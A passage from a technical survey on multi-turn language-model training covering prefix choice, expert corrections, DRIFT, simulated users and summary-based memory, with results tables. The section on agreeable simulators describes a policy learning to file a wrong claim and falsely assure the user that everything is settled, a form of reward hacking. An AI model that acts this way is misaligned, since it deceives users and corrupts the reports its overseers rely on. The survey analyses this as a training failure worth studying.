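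Results for the other losses in the study are inconclusive. With last-turn training, using the model's own prefixes raised the average by 2.0 points for DPO and by 3.7 for a form of REINFORCE leave-one-out. But for the latter, training every turn on logged prefixes (50.2%) beat training the last turn on the model's own prefixes (48.0%). REFUEL's lead over the 70-billion-parameter Llama at turn five, which the paper highlights, was 3 to 4 points, also within the noise.

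A second experiment avoids most of the length problem by taking the user's questions from existing datasets instead of a simulated user. The questions no longer depend on the policy's answers, but the policy still has to continue from its own earlier answers. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. When REBEL trained only the last turn, it won 73.4% on its own prefixes and 70.4% on logged prefixes. Training every turn on logged prefixes lowered the win rate to 34.4%. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the same four methods scored between 78.6% and 82.8%, too close to rank with confidence. The paper does not explain why training every turn on logged prefixes did so badly on one dataset and not the other.

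### Expert corrections

If a stronger model is available, it can provide training examples for the contexts the policy reaches. Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, runs the policy, or a mixture of the policy and an expert, and collects the expert's action for every visited state. It adds these examples to the dataset and retrains the policy. The training data therefore includes how the expert would continue after the policy's own mistakes. In theory, imitation error then grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically.

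In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer describes two difficulties with using DAgger for language models. First, the expert can't reuse its stored computations, so asking it at every step means reprocessing the transcript each time. Second, unit tests need a finished program, so they can't check a single corrective action in the middle of a task.

#### Handing over once

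On-policy expert corrections (OECs) avoid both problems with a single handover. The student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a turn drawn at random from the first 30 and finishes it. The system rewrites the student's turns in the expert's format without disclosing that another model wrote them. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, then the expert found it and submitted a working fix. Only trajectories that pass the tests enter the dataset, and the loss covers only the expert's turns.

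The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model that had already learned from 2,000 Claude trajectories, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert trajectories | 39.0% |
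| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The model trained on the mixture of 961 and 961 also solved 23 more of the 500 problems than the model trained on 2,000 full expert trajectories, a gain of 4.6 points from slightly less data. The gain is close to the sampling error, but the smaller student also improved more with corrections than with full expert trajectories.

The ablations show that the student's own text can easily spoil the data. When the loss also covered the student's turns, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.8% of problems, losing nearly all of its gain. Masking those turns made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model, but filtering mattered at both sizes. Some trajectories that passed the tests still contained long loops, such as the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads. Leaving these in lowered the larger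 model's score to 36.4%, although they made up only 3.6% of the data. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had reached before this training.

In these experiments, the student's turns were useful as context, but training on successful trajectories written entirely by the student brought little or no benefit at 7 billion parameters and made the larger model much worse.

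Lauffer and colleagues also report that later handovers help more, but the differences are too small to establish an order. The scores were 31.0% for handovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The training set keeps only successful trajectories, so it excludes situations that the expert couldn't rescue. The student's prefixes go out of date as it learns, and Lauffer and colleagues suggest further rounds of collection to refresh them.

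#### Switching at every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a procedure closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act. Either way, the system records what the teacher would do, and the student learns from those labels. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher acted in every turn of the first round, 80% of the turns in the second and 60% from then on.

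When the teacher takes 60% of the turns, more than 99% of contexts with ten earlier model turns contain at least one student turn, but only about one in 10,000 consists entirely of student turns. The method therefore trains on contexts that the student has altered and the teacher has kept on course. A second version lets the student act for up to 40 turns before the teacher takes over. This is similar to OECs, except that it also records teacher labels for the student's turns.

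The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The table gives the share of problems solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of full teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
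| Student first, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole trajectory and the teacher's token probabilities provide the training signal. The turn-by-turn mixture beat it by 3.9 and 3.6 points on two model sizes. Each difference is within sampling error, but their agreement makes the result more convincing. The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence, because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338.

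Imitation also used less data than the mixture, since only 684 teacher trajectories passed the tests. With equal numbers of training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 26% on a subset of 100 problems when trained on the mixture, while imitation peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%. A subset of that size has a wide margin of error, but a second measurement supports the explanation that imitation leads to context shift because the student trains only on the teacher's contexts. Li and colleagues let the students act alone and compared their token probabilities with the teacher's. Under imitation, the average divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. Under both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10.

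The results also suggest that moving to the student's own contexts too early can hurt performance. After about 3,000 training samples, the mixture solved 20% of the same 100 problems and on-policy distillation solved 13%. A weak student's first attempts often fail in uninformative ways, and the student learns little from labels on a transcript that is already beyond recovery. The two methods also use different training signals, so the contexts may not explain the whole difference.

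### DRIFT

All the methods so far either rerun the policy as it changes or call on an expert. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) samples the policy's conversations only once, before training, and reports results similar to multi-turn reinforcement learning. Its setting is narrow. The model gets up to five attempts at a problem, and after each wrong answer it receives the same message, "Incorrect. Please think again."

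The starting policy makes 16 trajectories for each problem. A trajectory that succeeds at attempt $L$ gets a return of $0.9^{L-1}$, and any trajectory loses up to 0.4 for repeating the same answers. Its training weight is

$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} e^{R(\tau_j)/\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Training is then supervised learning, with each example counting in proportion to its weight. For example, a group of four trajectories might include one that succeeds on the first attempt, one that gives three different answers and succeeds on the third, and two that each give five different answers and fail. Their weights are about 3.48, 0.52, 0 and 0, so the policy learns mainly from the quick success and, to a lesser extent, from the successful correction.

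The weights come from applying the optimal-policy formula that DPO is based on to whole trajectories. Reinforcement learning moves toward this optimal distribution by minimizing a KL divergence averaged over the current policy's trajectories, which requires new samples after every update. DRIFT reverses the direction of the divergence, so the average is over the optimal distribution and can be estimated by weighting stored samples from the starting policy. Both directions have the same solution if the model can represent the optimal distribution exactly; otherwise, they agree closely only near that distribution.

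The fixed message matters here, because with a real user the formula would, like DMPO's, try to make lucky replies more frequent.

DRIFT follows the formula except that it trains only on the last answer of each trajectory. In a successful trajectory every earlier answer was wrong, so giving the whole trajectory a large weight would teach the model to repeat those answers. The wrong answers stay in the context, so the model learns to continue from its own mistakes without copying them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, training on only the last answer gave higher accuracy than training on every answer in the trajectory.

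The table compares DRIFT with UFO, a multi-turn reinforcement learning method, and with supervised training that gives every trajectory a weight of one. Each score is the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over six mathematics and general benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | UFO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 60.5 |
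| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 | 50.0 | 56.1 | 55.6 |

The equal-weight version is a weak baseline because it trains the model to imitate failed answers as much as correct ones. UFO is the more important comparison, and DRIFT matches it on all three models. As the number of attempts increased, DRIFT's training time grew only slightly, as in supervised training, while UFO's grew considerably. Some of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so the scores partly measure guessing, since a model that is told it was wrong can eliminate options.

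DRIFT can work from a single set of samples because the contexts the model produces can't change much during training. Episodes are short, the feedback never changes, and the starting policy already makes the kinds of mistakes the trained model will have to correct. However, DRIFT can't reinforce a strategy that never appeared in the samples. When Mu and colleagues resampled from the updated policy halfway through training, the 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 60.5% to 61.2%. Splitting the training steps evenly between DRIFT and UFO did better, beating UFO alone by 2.3 points. The paper limits its claims to short tasks with a reliable checker and leaves open-ended dialogue to future work.

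### When logged prefixes are good enough

The amount of generation needed to use the policy's own prefixes depends on what a team already does. The table shows how many model turns it takes to produce one comparison at a random turn of a conversation with $H$ turns.

| Comparison | New model turns, on average | $H = 5$ | $H = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged prefix, next response only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
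| Logged prefix, both branches to the end | $H + 1$ | 6 | 51 |
| Own prefix, both branches to the end | $(3H + 1)/2$ | 8 | 75.5 |

Most of the compute goes to finishing the conversations. If a team already generates both branches to the end, having the policy write the prefix too adds only a third to a half more compute. The increase is much larger for a team that compares single responses, which also needs a source of user replies. In the first REFUEL experiment, each round took two hours of training on eight H100 GPUs. Expert corrections need no reward model, but turn-by-turn DAgger requires an expert response at every visited turn, while a single handover requires the expert only for the rest of the task.

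A quick estimate can show whether the full prefix-swap test is necessary. On a sample of logged prefixes, the team counts how often the policy takes a materially different action from the logged one, such as asking a question instead of filing a claim. Differences in wording alone should not count, since two models rarely write the same sentence. If the actions differ in 1% of turns, at most about 4% of contexts at turn five can have shifted, and logged prefixes are probably fine. If they differ in 10% of turns and conversations run to 20 turns, the upper limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative, so the team should run the test.

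Logged prefixes are good enough if, at the turns that determine the outcome of most conversations, the measured gap is small compared with the improvement the team hopes to get from training. The gap is most likely to be small when a recent version of the same policy wrote the logs, conversations are short and mistakes are easy to undo. It is specific to one policy and one set of logs, so the team needs to measure it again after a large update.

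When the gap is too large, the remedy depends on the team's resources. DRIFT suits short tasks with fixed feedback and a reliable checker. If a stronger model is available, its corrections on the student's prefixes are a practical choice, preferably mixed with full expert trajectories. If there is no expert but the environment can replay a conversation from the middle, REFUEL or reinforcement learning on outcomes can train the policy directly on its own contexts. In dialogue, that replay usually requires a simulated user.

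## Using simulated users to generate the context

In dialogue, a policy can train on its own earlier turns only if somebody replies to them, and people can't do this at the scale training needs. One experiment covered below ran ten training steps of 8,192 conversations each, about 82,000 in total. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 per conversation with a writing assistant, and the conversations averaged 28 minutes. At that rate, the ten steps would cost about $820,000 and take about 39,000 hours. The experiment instead used a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, and training took four to eight hours on 32 GPUs. However, a policy trained this way adapts to the simulator's habits, which may differ from those of real users.

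### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulator is an ordinary assistant model prompted to play the user. The prompt in CollabLLM gives the simulator a goal that the assistant it talks to can't see, and instructs it to put in little effort, start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.

A model prompted to play the user often slips back into behaving like an assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, set up conversations in which a user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases. Prompted models also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had left.

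The alternative is to fine-tune a model on messages that people wrote. Naous and colleagues used about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, to train UserLM-8b to predict the user's messages from the assistant's replies, instead of the reverse. The model also learned to predict a special token that marks the user leaving. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. On conversations by people who were not in the training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 21.4 for the assistant version of the same Llama model.

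Both kinds of simulator need a goal with the right amount of detail. Naous and colleagues found that they couldn't steer the simulator towards a task without a goal, but that it just copied out the text when given a complete specification. They therefore gave it a short summary of what the user wants. Wang and colleagues instead give the simulator the reference solution so that it can detect the assistant's mistakes, though it may reveal the solution too early.

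### How simulator error accumulates

Wang and colleagues prove that simulator error affects the result in the same way as policy error. Let $P_{\mathrm{real}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{sim}}$ be the probabilities of each reply from a real and a simulated user. The simulator's error at turn $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|P_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t) - P_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big\|_1\Big],$$

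where the average covers the policy's conversations with real users, and the norm adds up the absolute differences in probability over all replies. If $\delta_t = 0.1$, the two users could give the same reply 95% of the time.

As with policy errors, the differences between real and simulated transcripts add up from turn to turn. If the opening prompts are the same and each turn earns a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ in size, the gap in total reward satisfies

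$$\big|J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (H-t)\,\delta_t.$$

With seven turns, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1 per turn, the bound is 2.8 out of a possible 7, and it grows with the square of the number of turns. Many dialogue tasks instead give a single reward at the end, based only on the final transcript. The same argument then gives a bound of $R_{\max}\sum_t \delta_t$, which is 0.7 out of a possible 1 in this example and grows linearly.

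The theorem holds for one fixed policy. Training changes the policy and therefore the conversations over which $\delta_t$ is averaged, so a simulator that was accurate at first can become inaccurate as training proceeds.

### Static logs, naive and calibrated simulators

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two tasks. In one it tutors a student through hard mathematics problems, and in the other it helps a user edit a document. The editing score is BLEU, which measures the overlap between the final document and a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. All three versions used GRPO:

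- The static version trained on stored conversation histories.
- The naive interactive version talked to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model prompted to play the user.
- The calibrated version talked to the same Qwen model after fine-tuning on example conversations.

In the interactive versions, each prompt led to 32 conversations of up to seven rounds, with a reward only at the end. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs, with 200 test cases per task.

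| Training | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Editing (BLEU) | Average output length in editing (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 |
| Static logs | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 |
| Naive interactive | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 |
| Calibrated interactive | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 |

The clearest result is that training with the uncalibrated simulator made the model worse at editing. It scored 7.7 points below the model trained on static logs and 6.1 points below the model before any training. Calibrating the simulator removed this loss, but the resulting 0.8-point lead over static logs is within the noise. In mathematics, the calibrated simulator beat static logs by 6.5 points, but its 2.2-point lead over the uncalibrated simulator is too small to be sure of.

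Wang and colleagues blame the prompted simulator's habit of accepting wrong work or leaking the reference solution. The reward compared the final document with the reference, so leaked text could raise it directly. The simulator's approval could not, but if it came early, it could end the conversation before the policy had practised revising. The paper doesn't test these explanations separately.

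The 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations used for calibration came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user, although the paper describes calibration as grounding the simulator in human behaviour. The same model played the user at test time and judged the mathematics answers, so calibration taught the small simulator to imitate the user in the test. The result supports the theorem, since a simulator closer to the eventual user gave better training, but it doesn't show that the calibrated simulator behaves more like people.

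### How a policy exploits an agreeable simulator

Suppose the railway assistant files the wrong claim and says that everything is settled. A real passenger might check the amount and object, but an agreeable simulator thanks the assistant and leaves. A judge reading the transcript sees a short conversation with a satisfied customer, and may score it above another rollout in the same group that asks for the travel date and takes two turns longer. If so, GRPO makes the false assurance more likely, and repeated updates favour whatever most reliably wins the simulator's approval.

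An agent can exploit a simulated user even without a lenient judge. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents with a reward that checks the final state of a database. Training reward rose faster and higher when the simulated user's wording was predictable (temperature 0.1) than when it was more varied (temperature 1.0). But the agent trained with the predictable simulator got worse on τ²-bench, while the one trained with the more varied simulator maintained its performance.

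Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same pattern appears with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulator used for training. The simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, either prompted or fine-tuned on WildChat, and language-model judges supplied the reward. The held-out simulator in the table was trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. Scores run from 0 to 100.

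| Assistant | Score with prompted simulator | Score with held-out simulator | Win rate against initial assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with prompted simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted simulator raised the simulated score by 20 points, but people did not prefer the resulting assistant to the original. The held-out simulator ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it still showed a 12-point gain for the assistant trained with the prompted simulator. The judges were the same as in training, which may explain part of that gain.

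The 283 participants worked on blog posts, creative writing or personal statements for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply they preferred. This makes the comparison fair at each turn, but it doesn't show how either assistant performs when all the earlier replies are its own.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the prompted simulator, and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Starting from real opening messages and adding personas, such as an impatient user, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the initial assistant from 55.4% to 61.3%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a win rate of 68.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of that simulator raised it to 75.0%. A larger prompted simulator brought no clear gain. The choice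 of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's reactions.

If simulated users in a GRPO group have different personas, such as one impatient and one patient, the advantages partly measure which rollout had the easier user. Suh and colleagues therefore gave every rollout in a group the same persona.

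### CollabLLM's look-ahead reward

Training with a prompted simulator can still help real users, as CollabLLM shows. Its multiturn-aware reward scores a reply by what happens after it. The policy and the simulator continue the conversation from each candidate reply, and the reward is the average score of the results:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\big[R_{\mathrm{task}} + R_{\mathrm{judge}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1)\big].$$

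Here $g$ is the user's hidden goal, $R_{\mathrm{task}}$ compares the outcome with a reference solution, and $R_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The last term penalizes long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a Q-value estimated with a simulated user, except that the continuation stops after at most $w$ turns to save compute.

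In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply immediately gives code that wrongly removes common words. The other asks about the user's requirements. Judged on the task alone, both replies score zero, because one contains wrong code and the other has none. With a window of two turns, the question scores much higher, since the user's answers lead to correct code. Wu and colleagues found that two turns offered a good balance between performance and cost.

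They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In simulated tests, the best online version raised BLEU in document editing from 32.2 to 36.8 and accuracy on math problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Wang and colleagues later reproduced only the offline version, on Gemma, and found almost no gain.

In the user study, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a document over at least eight turns. Each worked with one of three anonymous assistants: the untrained Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the document and the whole experience at the end. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of the people who used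 CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document a score of 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model.

Unlike in the side-by-side study, each assistant here had to continue from its own earlier turns. But only about 67 people used each assistant. The study also didn't include a model trained with immediate rewards, so the look-ahead may not account for the whole gain. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

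It isn't obvious why CollabLLM helped people when Suh and colleagues' prompted simulator did not, since the two studies used nearly the same simulator prompt and the same types of writing. A reward based on a reference document can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' naive editing run had one too. CollabLLM's length penalty may be a factor, since the naive run had none and its outputs grew by more than half. The studies also differed in model size, training method and how people gave their judgements.

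### Comparing simulators with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer with a GPT-5.2 agent in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The table shows some differences in behaviour between people and GPT-4o as the simulator, in percent of user turns.

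| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Very short message | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite wording | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Change of strategy | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

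A simulator can be difficult for an assistant without being realistic. Naous and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score as an assistant on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% with a GPT-4o user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b, and they take the lower figure as more realistic. But UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't in the task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored only 62.0 on the index, and agents did worse with it than with people. The paper attributes this to UserLM-8b's trouble following complex instructions. A model fine-tuned on open-ended chat may simulate users well in that setting, as in Suh and colleagues' experiment, but simulate airline customers poorly.

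More capable models aren't always better at simulating users either. In the same τ-bench comparison, *OdysSim* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest simulators of behaviour, while an 8-billion-parameter model built to simulate people nearly matched real users in how it reacted.

Better prompts have a limited effect on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to a simulator's prompt, some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. A classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones with each of the several prompts tried, but changing the simulator's weights closed the gap.

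### Checks before trusting a simulator

The easiest check is to give the simulator a held-out human transcript up to some point and compare its next message with what the person wrote. Individual messages don't have to match, but over many transcripts the simulator should give short replies, object and leave the conversation about as often as real users do. Each person's conversations should all go in either the training set or the test set, as in Naous and colleagues' split.

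Language models are poor judges of which dialogues look realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge scored simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 vs. 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer and had more follow-ups. A classifier is more useful, but a simulator trained to fool a fixed classifier can become less natural. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) avoids this by retraining the classifier along with the simulator.

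Held-out turns only show how people reacted to the assistants in the logs. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected conversations with both a good and a bad shopping recommender, to test whether a simulator reacts realistically to assistant behaviour it hasn't seen. Simulators trained on human data adapted better than a prompted one, though all fell short of real users.

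The next check is to run the trained policy with several simulators, including at least one not used in training. If the gain appears only with the training simulator, the policy has probably learned that simulator's quirks. Results can also depend on the measure used. When *FIGS* (2026) replaced its simulator with a stronger one, the rate of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, hardly changed, but one assistant's failure rate on a second measure rose from 17% to 42%. Even a large panel of simulators can mislead, because models from different families may share the same biases, as *MIMESIS* (2026) notes about its own nine simulated users.

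The last check is a small live trial. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a subset of the simulated tasks, covering every domain and both easy and hard cases, to check whether the agents rank in the same order. If people choose between two assistants, about 300 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%. Several choices by one person count for less than the same number from different people. Each participant should stay with one assistant for a whole conversation, so that the trial covers the contexts that assistant creates.

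If simulated reward keeps rising while the live win rate stays near 50%, more training with the same simulator is unlikely to help. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from real prefixes and running them for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to accumulate. But a simulation that is too short can end before the benefit of a clarifying question appears. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated assistant, which requires collecting some human data again.

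## Training a model that writes its own memory

A simulated user supplies only the replies, and everything the model wrote earlier stays in the transcript. In long agent runs, the transcript outgrows the model's input window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that agents often shorten their context even before the window is full, since models get worse at using very long inputs. The model usually summarizes its history and continues from the summary. It then writes most of its own context and can no longer read anything it left out of the summary.

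### When the summary becomes the state

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, describe this formally and introduce a training method called SUPO. Let $o_t$ be the tool's result, $L$ a length limit and $v$ a fixed instruction to summarize. The next state is

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (s_t, a_t, o_t) & \text{if this is shorter than } L, \\ (s_t, a_t, o_t, v) & \text{if it has reached } L, \\ (s_0, a_t) & \text{if } s_t \text{ already contains } v. \end{cases}$$

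In the last case, the action $a_t$ is the summary, and the next state consists only of the first prompt $s_0$ and this summary. An episode with $I$ summaries therefore splits into $I+1$ segments, each with its own context.

Different histories always give different states when the model keeps the full transcript, but they may give the same state once a summary replaces it. Suppose one railway passenger writes "Don't file anything until I've seen the form" and another doesn't. If the summaries of the two conversations are the same, the policy can't treat the passengers differently.

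Once the model has written a summary, the next state is fixed, so the summary adds nothing to the luck term in Xiong and colleagues' formula. The summary affects the reward only through later turns.

Other methods differ in what they erase and when. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model read a long document in chunks and overwrite a fixed-length memory after each one. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has the model rewrite a combined record of notes and reasoning at every turn. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent open a branch for a subtask and return with a short message, after which the branch's steps disappear from the context. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MemAct, in which the model chooses individual turns to delete and writes a note to replace them.

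| Method | What the model writes | When | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | A new memory of up to 1,024 tokens | After every chunk | Final answer |
| MEM1 | A new internal state | Every turn | Final answer or shop score |
| SUPO | A summary | When the context is nearly full | Final answer |
| Context-Folding | A message about a finished subtask | When the model chooses | Final result, with penalties along the way |
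| MemAct | A note and a list of turns to delete | When the model chooses | Final answer, with a penalty for exceeding limits |

### One reward for several segments

Lu and colleagues show that the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, is a sum over segments:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{i=0}^{I}\; \sum_{t \in \text{segment } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_0,\, m_i,\, \text{turns since } m_i\big)\Big].$$

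Here $m_i$ is the summary that opens segment $i$, except in the first segment, which has none. The last action of every segment but the final one is the summary that opens the next one. The same reward $R(\tau)$ multiplies every term, so training makes a summary more probable if the episode succeeds.

SUPO replaces the raw reward with GRPO's advantage, calculated over whole rollouts rather than segments. If one rollout succeeds in three segments and another fails in one, averaging over rollouts gives advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging over the four segments would give +0.58 and −1.73, so each segment of the successful rollout would count for less just because that rollout was longer.

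SUPO also excludes a rollout from the loss if it reaches the limit on steps or summaries before answering. Otherwise, training would penalize good summaries in episodes that just ran too long. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training a 32-billion-parameter model on CodeGym, where the agent solves problems by calling functions, and a 36-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions.

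| Training | CodeGym | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the full history | 44.5 | 39.0 |
| SUPO | 47.7 | 53.0 |
| SUPO, advantage averaged over segments | 42.1 | 49.0 |
| SUPO, unfinished rollouts included | 45.3 | 44.0 |

The two test sets have only 128 and 100 problems, so SUPO's 14-point lead on BrowseComp-Plus is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and its other differences from the alternatives could easily be due to chance. SUPO could also use three times as many tokens per search question as GRPO. On CodeGym the two had equal total token limits, and SUPO matched GRPO with a context window one-eighth the size. Including unfinished rollouts in training had a clearer effect on behaviour than on scores, as the models trained this way gradually stopped writing summaries.

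MemAgent and MEM1 also learn from outcomes alone. MemAgent gives every memory update the advantage computed from the final answer. Its 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80.5% of questions about 7,000-token texts and 71.1% about 3.5-million-token texts, although its window held only about 8,000 tokens. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure got much worse as texts grew longer. MEM1 trained on tasks that combined two questions. On tasks that combined sixteen, it answered about two correctly, 3.5 times as many as an untrained model twice its size, which averaged about 0.6.

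With only an outcome reward, Context-Folding agents did token-heavy work in the main thread or stayed in a branch after finishing its subtask. Sun and colleagues therefore add token-level penalties to the reward: −1 in the main thread once it fills half the window (except in turns that open a branch), −0.2 in a branch that GPT-5-nano judges to have strayed from its subtask, and −1 in a failed tool call. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the same 36-billion-parameter model solved after training.

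| Agent | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GRPO | 327,000 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summaries, GRPO | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, GRPO | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding, GRPO with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Any of these differences could be due to chance, but the change in behaviour is clearly too large for that. On BrowseComp-Plus, plain GRPO lowered the share of tasks that the folding agent finished within its limits from 81% to 74%, while GRPO with penalties raised it to 94%. The penalties also shortened the main thread from 22,300 tokens under plain GRPO to about 7,800.

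Neither SUPO nor Context-Folding was compared with the simplest alternative, hiding old tool outputs and keeping everything else. In preliminary tests on 50 software tasks, *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that this rule did about as well as summaries from a language model that wasn't trained to write them. Summaries from a trained model need to do better than this rule to justify their extra complexity.

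### Training each segment in its own context

The gradient formula conditions every action on the text the model had when it acted. Training software often stores an episode as one growing transcript, which is wrong for these agents. Suppose the passenger gives a travel date in the first segment, the summary omits it, and the assistant asks for it in the second. The question was sensible given the summary, but it looks careless in the joined transcript because the date is already there. Training on that transcript would adjust how the model acts in a context it never had.

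*MemOPD* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in 64 trajectories from a 3-billion-parameter search agent. Joining the history changed the most probable token at 651 of 12,083 positions. It also affected clipping, which limits how far PPO can move a token's probability in one update. Before any update, the old and new policies are identical, so no token should reach the limit, but 13.3% did with the joined history.

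The same paper tested how much true contexts help when a larger teacher model scores the student's actions. On two-question tasks, a teacher that read the joined history raised the F1 score by 5.6% over PPO alone, and one that read the true contexts raised it by a further 7.0%.

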